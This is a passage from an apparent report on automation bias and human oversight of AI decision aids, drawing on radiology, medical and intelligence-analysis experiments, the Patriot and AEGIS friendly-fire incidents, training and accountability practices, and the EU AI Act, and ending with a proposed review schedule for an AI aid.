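*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool estimated how likely each finding was and flagged any it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these estimates from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the estimates and could revise their answers. Those who saw the estimates from the start agreed with 71% of the AI's flags,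 compared with 65% for those who answered first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *From Tool to Teammate*. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven of the doctors could use the AI from the start, and the other 43 gave their own answers before using it.

| Measure | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
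| Radiologists' accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Doctors' average score | 85% | 82% |

The doctors who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, so having the AI mattered more than whether they saw its analysis before or after answering. Neither experiment found a significant overall difference between the two orders, although doctors who saw the advice first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

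On clear-cut findings, where experts rarely disagree, seeing the AI's advice before answering raised the radiologists' accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. If those small differences are real, showing advice first produces more correct answers as long as the AI is wrong on less than a third of such findings. The AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy may therefore do better to show advice from an accurate AI first. Having people answer first makes more sense where a rare wrong answer could do great harm.

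Answering before seeing the AI's output can also turn over-reliance into under-reliance. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's estimates, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with its flags, although the AI alone was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

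Everett's doctors were more willing to change their minds. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Their AI compared the two sets of answers in writing and criticised both, which may have given them more reason to reconsider than a percentage and a triangle would.

The radiologists' anchoring was mostly confined to findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups agreed with it almost equally often (67% and 65%). The radiologists may have looked harder when an animal's life was at stake. An analyst can't count on the same protection, because she often doesn't know that a report is critical until she has understood it. The delivery at the port, for example, looked routine.

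The radiologists took no longer on average when they answered first, and Everett's doctors took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had to look at the X-ray or read the case anyway, but the analyst would have to read reports that the aid was supposed to read for her, which could take hours. She could limit the extra time by answering first only on the questions that decide the assessment.

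### Making people stop and think

Writing an answer first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that keeps people from quickly accepting advice and makes them reason. Others show the advice only on request or make the user wait while it loads. The idea came from checklists in aviation and "time-outs" in medical diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than they did with ordinary explanations. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people often found the most effective measures frustrating.

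Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much like effortful thinking. A pause gives people time to think, but they can also just wait for it to end.

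A pause may be more useful if people answer a question during it. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan of its steps and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth went straight to the draft.

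The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining them with what-if questions was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, users found the what-if questions more helpful. An organisation that chose between the two based on staff preference would probably choose the less effective one.

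A useful question for the fertiliser-plant analyst might be "What does this summary assume about the files in the folder?" It could lead her to ask whether the aid can read scans. But if the same question appears every morning, she may soon type the same reply without thinking. Ghosh's participants did not use the questions for long enough to show whether that happens.

A dissertation on the open repository Zenodo reports a much larger benefit in an experiment on intelligence tasks. The experiment compared three measures with a control condition among 156 participants. Adversarial questioning challenged their reasoning, alternative scenarios prompted them to consider other explanations, and probability aids helped them reason about likelihoods. The tasks covered signals, geospatial and open-source intelligence, with evidence of low or high ambiguity. Adversarial questioning raised accuracy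 by 13 percentage points and helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

If the groups were equal, 39 people used each measure, which is enough to detect an effect as large as the one reported. That effect works out to 13 points, give or take about four. But that leaves only 13 people per measure in each discipline, too few to tell whether questioning works better on intercepted messages than on satellite images.

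The participants' background matters more than their number, and the abstract doesn't say whether they were working analysts. Zenodo doesn't review the quality of deposits, and it is unclear whether a university examined the dissertation. The reported effect is 1.3 standard deviations, which would be remarkable for a set of questions when other forcing measures have had no effect. The result justifies repeating the experiment with analysts, but it is too weak to predict how much they would gain.

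### When explanations help

An explanation can make the aid look competent, and people may then accept its advice without following the argument. The explanation may therefore fail to expose bad advice, even if the designer hoped it would let users see where the reasoning goes wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment described in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026). Clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases with the help of an AI model. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points from the baseline without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but this 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant.

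Because the losses were so much larger than the gains, such an aid would lower average accuracy if it gave biased advice in more than about 20% to 28% of cases. The experiment predates today's language models, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but it is still a clear example of explanations failing to protect trained people.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Suppose the analyst's aid writes that "recent deliveries fit the plant's usual pattern". To check that, she has to read the forty reports, which is as much work as answering the question herself. If the aid instead lists the 12 deliveries it found alongside a list of last year's purchases, she can compare the two in a few minutes.

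*AI Watchdog* cites another experiment that fits this account. People were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less likely still when they saw the complete solution, probably because it left them less to reconstruct. In data analysis, people also became better at checking and steering an AI when it divided the task into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

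A language model can answer questions about its advice, which a fixed explanation can't do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin et al., 2026) reports that such conversations can help people rely on AI more appropriately, but can also increase over-reliance when the AI is wrong. An analyst who asks "Are you sure?" may get a second fluent argument for the same mistake. She would learn more by asking for the passage that supports the claim and reading it.

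The way a language model presents its reasoning may still matter a great deal. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors did not improve significantly with an ordinary version of GPT-4. The doctors in Everett's trial did improve with a version that compared and criticised both sets of answers. The criticism may not be the reason, because these doctors were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

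In the trial that Schneier discusses, explanations also made the Israeli soldiers less averse to AI, but a designer should keep an explanation only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

### Showing how sure the aid is

An analyst can use confidence figures to decide which statements to check, provided the figures are calibrated. Suppose that, in a set of 100 statements, 60 have a confidence of 99%, 30 have 90% and ten have 50%. If those figures are accurate, the set contains about 8.6 errors. Suppose also that she has time to check 20 statements and always recognises an error. Checking 20 at random would leave about 6.9 errors, while checking all ten at 50% and ten of those at 90% would leave about 2.6.

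*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust its housing estimates. But the format of such figures can mislead people, as the red triangles did in Fogliato's experiment.

| Radiologists who identified the finding | AI confidence 55–59%, no triangle | AI confidence 60–65%, triangle |
|---|---|---|
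| Advice first | 20% | 48% |
| Own answer first | 25% | 40% |

A difference of a few points in confidence should hardly change anyone's mind. The share rose by 15 points among radiologists who had answered before seeing the triangle, so the findings above the threshold were probably somewhat easier to see. It rose by 28 points among those who saw the triangle first, which suggests that the triangle added about 13 points. Designers who turn a percentage into a warning symbol make part of the decision for the user.

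Showing how many sources agree is similarly risky. Wang and colleagues describe research in which AI summaries made polarised social-media discussions look balanced, and displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed pushed readers towards the majority view. The analyst may dismiss the one report that matters if her screen shows that the other 39 found nothing unusual.

A confidence figure can't reflect a report that the aid never read, so she still needs a list of the files it could not open.

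### Links from claims to sources

A link beside each sentence can take the analyst straight to the passage it is based on. This makes a false statement much easier to catch, because she no longer has to search forty reports for the original. Direct tests of such links in analytic work are hard to find, but experiments on summaries show why the original text matters.

Wang and colleagues asked 278 online participants whether they would buy four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants saw a product description, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary and the reviews were each either positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

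Whichever source participants read first anchored their opinions. Reviews could shift an opinion formed from the summary, but not the reverse. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. This order effect supports showing the analyst important originals before the summary. If she has to start with the summary, reading the originals can still correct her opinion.

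In the experiment, everyone saw both sources, but an analyst with a link has to decide to click it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to follow the links after it. Even an unopened link can reassure her, because a sentence with a source beside it looks as if someone has checked it. A designer could make the passage open automatically next to the sentence, but this would make the screen more crowded.

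Links do little to expose omissions, because the summary had no sentence that could link to the missing port report. The aid also needs to list the reports it did not cite. If the summary draws on 31 of the 40 reports, and the aid left six unused and could not read another three, she has nine to open herself, including the port report. At three minutes each, that takes 27 minutes, compared with two hours for all 40.

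### A second reviewer, human or AI

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Let *p* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let *r* measure how strongly their misses coincide, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%, so the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors that the first let through. If the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0.5, both miss 12%, and the second reviewer catches only 40% of the errors that the first let through. A second AI model that also skips scans won't catch the missed port report, however well it reads typed text.

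If the second reviewer sees the first answer, the two are more likely to make the same errors. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but in 48% of a sample of 29 cases, its analysis still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. When the AI had worked on matching cases without seeing a doctor's answer, this happened in only 3%. The AI's agreement may therefore have repeated the doctor's opinion rather than independently confirmed it.

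The analyst can easily remedy this by giving the AI the question and the evidence in a new session, without her own view. A human colleague should likewise form a view before reading her draft. This takes far more time, because he has to read much of the same material, so most organisations could do it only for important assessments. If he reads the draft first, he may miss the same things she did. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs caught no more errors than individuals.

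Agreement among several AI models can also put pressure on a person. If two models trained on much the same text contradict an analyst, she may feel outvoted even though they are repeating the same mistake. An organisation could measure this effect with the method used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which records people's answers and confidence before and after advice from one or several AIs.

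Someone also has to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. Siddique expects that engineers may doubt a hazard if the AI did not list it. A sensible rule is therefore to let the AI add possibilities to the analyst's list, but to let the analyst remove one of her own only if she writes down a reason other than the AI's failure to list it.

### One assessment from question to sign-off

The analyst's government asks whether the fertiliser plant has begun to buy equipment for making weapons. The sequence below combines the arrangements above, but nobody has tested them all together.

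| Step | What the analyst does | What the aid does | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Writes down what she would expect to see if the answer were yes | Nothing | The question and the expected signs |
| 2. Search | Sets the search terms | Ranks and translates reports, and lists files it can't read | The terms, the aid's version and the unread files |
| 3. First view | Reads key originals and all unread files, then **commits to a judgement and a probability** | Nothing | Her judgement, with the time and the files she opened |
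| 4. Challenge | Gives the aid the question and folder, but not her view | Lists explanations and evidence, with links to passages | The full output |
| 5. Revision | Checks the passages and **commits to a revised judgement** | Finds further passages on request | Each change and her reason for it |
| 6. Second reader | Discusses the case with a colleague who has first written his own view | Nothing | His first view and any remaining disagreement |
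| 7. Sign-off | Answers her supervisor's questions | Nothing | The supervisor's name, the passages he checked and the final text |

In step 3, she opens the port scan because it is on the list of unread files. She recognises that the plant has never bought such equipment before, and puts the chance that it is for weapons at 60%. The aid's output in step 4 does not mention the delivery, but she gives that no weight because the record shows that the aid couldn't read the scan.

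The aid does find something she had overlooked, a two-year-old report about plans to expand the plant's water treatment, which might explain the purchase. After reading the original passage, she lowers her estimate to 45% and records why. Her colleague, who worked without seeing her figure, estimates 30%. They find that they disagree about whether a water-treatment system would use this equipment, so they ask an engineer rather than just average their estimates.

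The final text should separate the delivery, which the evidence shows happened, from its purpose, which remains uncertain. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied how UK officials respond to intelligence that analysts have produced with AI. It recommends describing the AI's limitations in standard wording that non-specialists can follow, with technical details available on request. The organisation that produces the assessment remains responsible for weighing the AI's error rates, so the analyst can't leave that to the minister.

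The officials were more willing to trust intelligence produced with AI when sources that didn't involve AI supported it. The analyst therefore needs to say where the support came from. Two AI summaries of the same port report count as one source, even if they arrive through different departments.

All this takes much longer than editing an AI draft. An organisation might reserve the full sequence for assessments that could lead to an inspection or a military response, and keep only the search, the first view and the sign-off for routine days. The record can also become a formality, and Stein warns that one that merely copies the AI's reasoning only looks like a review. The supervisor should ask the analyst to explain one or two of her changes using the original documents.

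If she gets the answer wrong, the record will help him tell the three failures apart. It shows whether she opened the port report, how she interpreted it in her first view, and whether she dropped it after reading the aid's output.

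## Keeping skill, understanding and responsibility in the organisation

An analyst can follow a careful sequence for each assessment only if her employer allows for it. The employer decides how she trains, whether she ever works without the aid, who tells her about a software update and who answers for a mistake. The US Army and the US Navy allow an unusually close comparison of such decisions, because both have run highly automated air-defence systems since the 1980s but gave their crews very different instructions.

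### How the Army ran Patriot

The Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as a psychologist. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more things can cause errors, including friendly aircraft.

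When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, with apparent success. Hawley writes that the Army afterwards reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that this information was never included in operator training.

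During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In the first friendly-fire incident, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead. This was mode confusion, and the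 commanders' new safeguard had helped to cause it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software. That approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties. The board also blamed the very poor performance of equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, and weak links between Patriot and other systems. It warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Automation bias is therefore one plausible cause among several.

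Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of its engagements, but only about one in every 20,500 friendly sorties ended in a shootdown. A manager who saw only the second figure might have thought the system almost perfect. An organisation that introduces an AI aid should report both its errors per case and how often its alarms are wrong.

Skill atrophy may have contributed too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on officers who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. According to the briefing, some of the skills they needed to track all air traffic "have atrophied". This diagnosis is not backed by test scores, and officers who joined during those 12 years may never have had the skills.

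### How the Navy ran AEGIS

The Navy's AEGIS system can also identify and engage targets automatically, but Kahn and colleagues find that Navy training and doctrine favour human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Crews can also switch on some automatic functions separately, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. The two services therefore differed in their equipment as well as their policies.

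On 3 July 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the ship's crew concluded that it was flying at fighter speed and descending for a possible attack. The captain ordered two missiles fired when the airliner was nine miles away.

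In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew rejected a correct identification, but according to press accounts of the official investigation, the crew misread correct data on speed and altitude. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* adds that at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. In both versions, people replaced a correct output with a wrong belief of their own. But if the crew misread the display, the case shows the effects of stress and expectation more than distrust of the machine.

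Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual's warning that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, as evidence that the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical. However, the manual dates from 1991, so it doesn't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier. Crews that distrust their equipment also need a safe way to act on their doubts, but the manual told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response.

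A more recent accident shows that Navy crews can also trust their equipment too much. In December 2024 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two friendly fighters over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. The ship's observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the identification equipment and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. Investigators nevertheless found an "expectation and false belief" on board that both were working.

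U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident partly to a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The cruiser and its aircraft carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea.

These few accidents do not establish that either service's approach is safer. They occurred in different conditions, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often each crew could have made such a mistake. They do show that a general instruction to trust or distrust the machine does not help crews recognise when it is likely to be wrong, which is what they most need to know.

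### Training with real failures

People seem to check an automated aid more thoroughly after it has misled them than after a warning that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). They had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some received wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that the aid could fail. The first group later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, though their checking was still incomplete. The experiment was too small to show how many more wrong diagnoses people would catch after such training.

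The result fits Skitka's finding that an instruction to verify had no significant effect, and the finding in Pakistan that planted errors misled physicians who had received AI training. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications.

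Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Crews had probably learned to handle the failures they had practised, but had learned much less about handling failures in general. He also notes that the Army did not substantially lengthen its training, so we can't judge from these tests what a more thorough programme could achieve.

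A training set for the analyst who watches the fertiliser plant might contain ten folders. The aid leaves out a scan in one, reports a delayed order as cancelled in another, and confuses two companies in a third. Its output for the other seven is correct. She works through all ten without knowing which outputs are wrong, then compares her answers with the originals. The set includes correct outputs because a set full of errors would teach her to reject everything. The next set should contain different errors, or she will just learn to look for missing scans.

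### New software and new staff

A software update can leave trained users without the skills they need. The Army developed a major software upgrade for Patriot partly to fix the problems seen in Iraq, and Hawley's team watched a unit prepare to test it. The unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives, a failure that attendance records alone would not have revealed. Army evaluators concluded that the upgrade required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

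After each update, users need to know which errors have gone, which are new and what to do differently. A short exercise with five or ten outputs from the new version would probably teach them more than release notes. The same applies to changes in procedure. The order that kept Patriot's launchers on standby changed what "ready" meant in practice, so crews needed to rehearse it as they would new software.

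New staff should learn the central parts of the task before they use the aid for them. The coding and school experiments support this, since people who practised with unrestricted AI learned less. The Army did nearly the opposite with Patriot. It put inexperienced people in key crew positions and, according to Hawley, moved them on before they became truly proficient.

A junior analyst could start with the aid's search and translation tools, and receive its summaries only after she passes a test on raw reports. Nobody has established how many cases she needs to work through first. The rule should allow exceptions, because the guided mathematics tutor did no measurable harm and newer customer-support agents gained most from AI suggestions. An aid that asks a junior analyst questions about a report may be safe to introduce earlier than one that summarises it for her.

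### The price of unaided practice

Experienced staff also need to do some work without the aid, and an organisation can calculate how much time this adds. Suppose an analyst takes four hours to complete a case alone and two with the aid. A hundred cases then take 400 hours without the aid and 200 with it, a saving of 50%. If analysts do ten of the 100 cases alone, the total rises to 220 hours and the saving falls to 45%.

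| Arrangement for 100 cases | Hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| All without the aid | 400 | 0% |
| All with the aid | 200 | 50% |
| 10 alone, 90 with the aid | 220 | 45% |
| 25 alone, 75 with the aid | 250 | 37.5% |
| All with the aid, plus 10 old cases alone for practice | 240 | 40% |

If *s* is the saving with the aid on every case and *q* is the share of live cases that people do alone, the remaining saving is

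*s* × (1 − *q*).

Working on old cases costs more because it produces nothing for a reader, but these cases have known answers, so they can show whether skill is declining. Live cases provide practice at half the extra cost but usually can't be scored. A sensible programme would use mostly live cases and keep the old ones for the yearly test.

The practice can be worthwhile even if it prevents few mistakes. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, as in the earlier example, the 20 extra hours per 100 cases are justified if they prevent one missed error in every 500 cases. When the error could hide a weapons programme, preventing far fewer would justify the extra hours.

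Faster aids will make unaided practice harder to defend. If a case takes four hours alone and half an hour with the aid, doing ten of 100 cases alone reduces the time saved by only a tenth, from 87.5% to about 79%. But those ten cases take 40 of the team's 85 hours, compared with 40 of 220 when an aided case took two hours. A manager looking at the timesheet will see nearly half of the team's time going to a tenth of its output.

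Analysts may also make more errors on the cases they do without the aid. If they are right 80% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, doing ten of every 100 cases alone adds one wrong answer on average. The organisation can catch some of these errors by running the aid after the analyst has committed to her answer. In medicine this check is essential, since a patient shouldn't receive a worse diagnosis so that the doctor can practise.

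Someone other than the analyst should choose the unaided cases, preferably at random, because people will otherwise pick the easy ones. The selection must also include rare and difficult cases, since the Patriot officers had trained mainly against one kind of target. Hawley warns that even frequent simulator sessions may not prepare people for extreme situations, which are hard to simulate and are when their skill matters most.

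No experiment has shown that 10% is enough. The pilots in the 1971 study lost much of their procedural skill in four months without flying, which suggests that the gaps between unaided cases should be shorter than four months. An analyst who does ten of her 100 cases a year without AI would work unaided about once every five weeks. That seems a reasonable place to start, and her yearly test would show whether she needs more practice.

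### Making people answerable

People check more carefully when they expect to explain how accurate they were. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested several kinds of accountability using a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not show the same reduction. An employer who holds analysts to account for the number of reports they finish may therefore get faster work without any extra checking.

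The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because professionals feel accountable without being told. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible in the first place.

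The people in both experiments knew beforehand what they would have to explain. Neither experiment tested the effect of punishing someone after an accident. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had brought Patriot's launchers to ready, because it found there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so his account also supports his own earlier advice, but the Defense Science Board criticised the training too.

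After the *Vincennes* disaster, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approved the findings and withdrew an administrative censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy disciplined nobody, but the Pentagon planned to change the ships' displays and test operators' psychological readiness. Those measures addressed possible causes, whereas a reprimand alone would have left the next crew with the same display.

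The Navy relieved the *Gettysburg*'s captain of command, and the admiral in charge of US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and crews who were not proficient. Accountability should reach that level. The analyst can answer for whether she opened the port report, but her managers must answer for whether she had time to read it and knew that the aid skipped scans. Otherwise, human control can amount to little more than what Hawley calls "a warm body" at the controls.

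### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

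These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 14 would therefore probably not protect the fertiliser-plant analyst, though it could cover an AI system in a hospital. Even where the article applies, awareness is a low standard. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew in theory that a single warning message was not enough reason to do so.

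The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers military systems but is not legally binding. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It calls for personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", but it sets no test of whether training achieves this. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons goes further and calls for measures to detect and correct automation bias. Because the draft concerns weapons, even a final version might not cover a tool that only summarises reports.

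US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose standards followed the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists nine of these standards, including requirements to describe the quality of sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. McMahon works out what two of them would require of an AI tool. For example, if a surveillance team reports that a driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool would have to give those facts and their source before calling the driving "evasive".

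McMahon, a government analyst, noted that the directive, last amended in December 2022, did not explicitly address the role of technology. He called for an update that would make the human analyst's responsibility clear. The standards mainly assess the finished product, so a supervisor who applied them to the text alone could approve a well-sourced assessment from someone who can no longer do the work without the aid.

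Aviation guidance comes closest to recommending unaided practice. In 2013, a US Federal Aviation Administration safety alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The agency's 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management, also a recommendation, covers monitoring and the use of automation as well. This broader scope matters because the Boeing 747 pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill but often lost track of where they were. For an analyst, the equivalent of hand flying would be typing her own summary, which is much less important than noticing the strange delivery.

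None of these texts gives a number for how many wrong outputs people must catch or how much unaided skill they must keep, so each organisation has to set its own minimums.

### A review schedule

The schedule below uses the methods described earlier for testing over-reliance, system understanding and unaided skill. The independent reviewer should be someone who didn't choose the aid and whose budget doesn't depend on it. Hawley's experience shows why. When earlier Patriot tests revealed problems with operators' performance, developers dismissed them as training issues to fix later. Those requesting release of the new software then mostly ignored similar problems in its own test.

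| When | What to measure | Who sees the results | What should restrict the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The aid's errors on each kind of material; people's unaided scores, taken twice; their reliance on right and wrong advice; their predictions of its errors | Team, head of analysis, independent reviewer | People miss more serious facts with the aid than without it. **Don't launch that function.** |
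| After each update | Results on a fixed set of cases; a short prediction test | Team, the aid's technical manager, independent reviewer | The new version fails a serious case that the old one passed, or leaves an unread file off its list. **Return to the old version.** |
| Monthly | Share of original reports opened; errors found in the aid's output; unaided cases completed | Team and supervisor | Checking falls below half its early level for two months. **Require full reading of a random sample and bring the yearly tests forward.** |
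| Yearly | All the pre-launch tests again, with learners scored separately | Team, head of analysis, independent reviewer | People follow more than 25% of wrong advice, or find 20 percentage points fewer facts unaided. **Limit the aid to search and translation.** If they do worse with it than without it, **withdraw it.** |

Individual scores should go only to the analyst and her trainer. If they affect her promotion, she has a reason to prepare for the test instead of changing how she works. The reviewer needs the team's results and the authority to restrict the aid without asking the people who bought it.

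All the numbers in the last column are judgement calls. A 25% limit for wrong advice might be too loose for nuclear safeguards and too strict for sorting mail. The 20-point limit is based on what a small team can detect, but a smaller decline could still be dangerous. The threshold for checking, a drop by half over two months, is a guess at what separates a real change from a busy spell.

The rule that people should not do worse with the aid than without it is less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide which errors count as serious. The measurements are also uncertain. If a team of 12 has a true over-reliance rate of 25% and each member completes ten trials with wrong advice, the measured rate could easily be 13 percentage points too high or too low. The organisation should repeat the test when a score is near the limit and, where a mistake could do great harm, restrict the aid until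 the second result is available.

A restriction is only realistic if people can do the extra work. In the earlier example, a team that does ten of every 100 cases without the aid needs 220 hours per 100 cases. If its employer has cut staff to match those hours, the team can complete only 55 of the 100 cases when the aid is unavailable. The head of analysis should decide before launch which cases would come first, and have the team practise working without the aid for a week.

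The Patriot units had no such fallback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though Iraq happened to launch no more missiles for it to stop.
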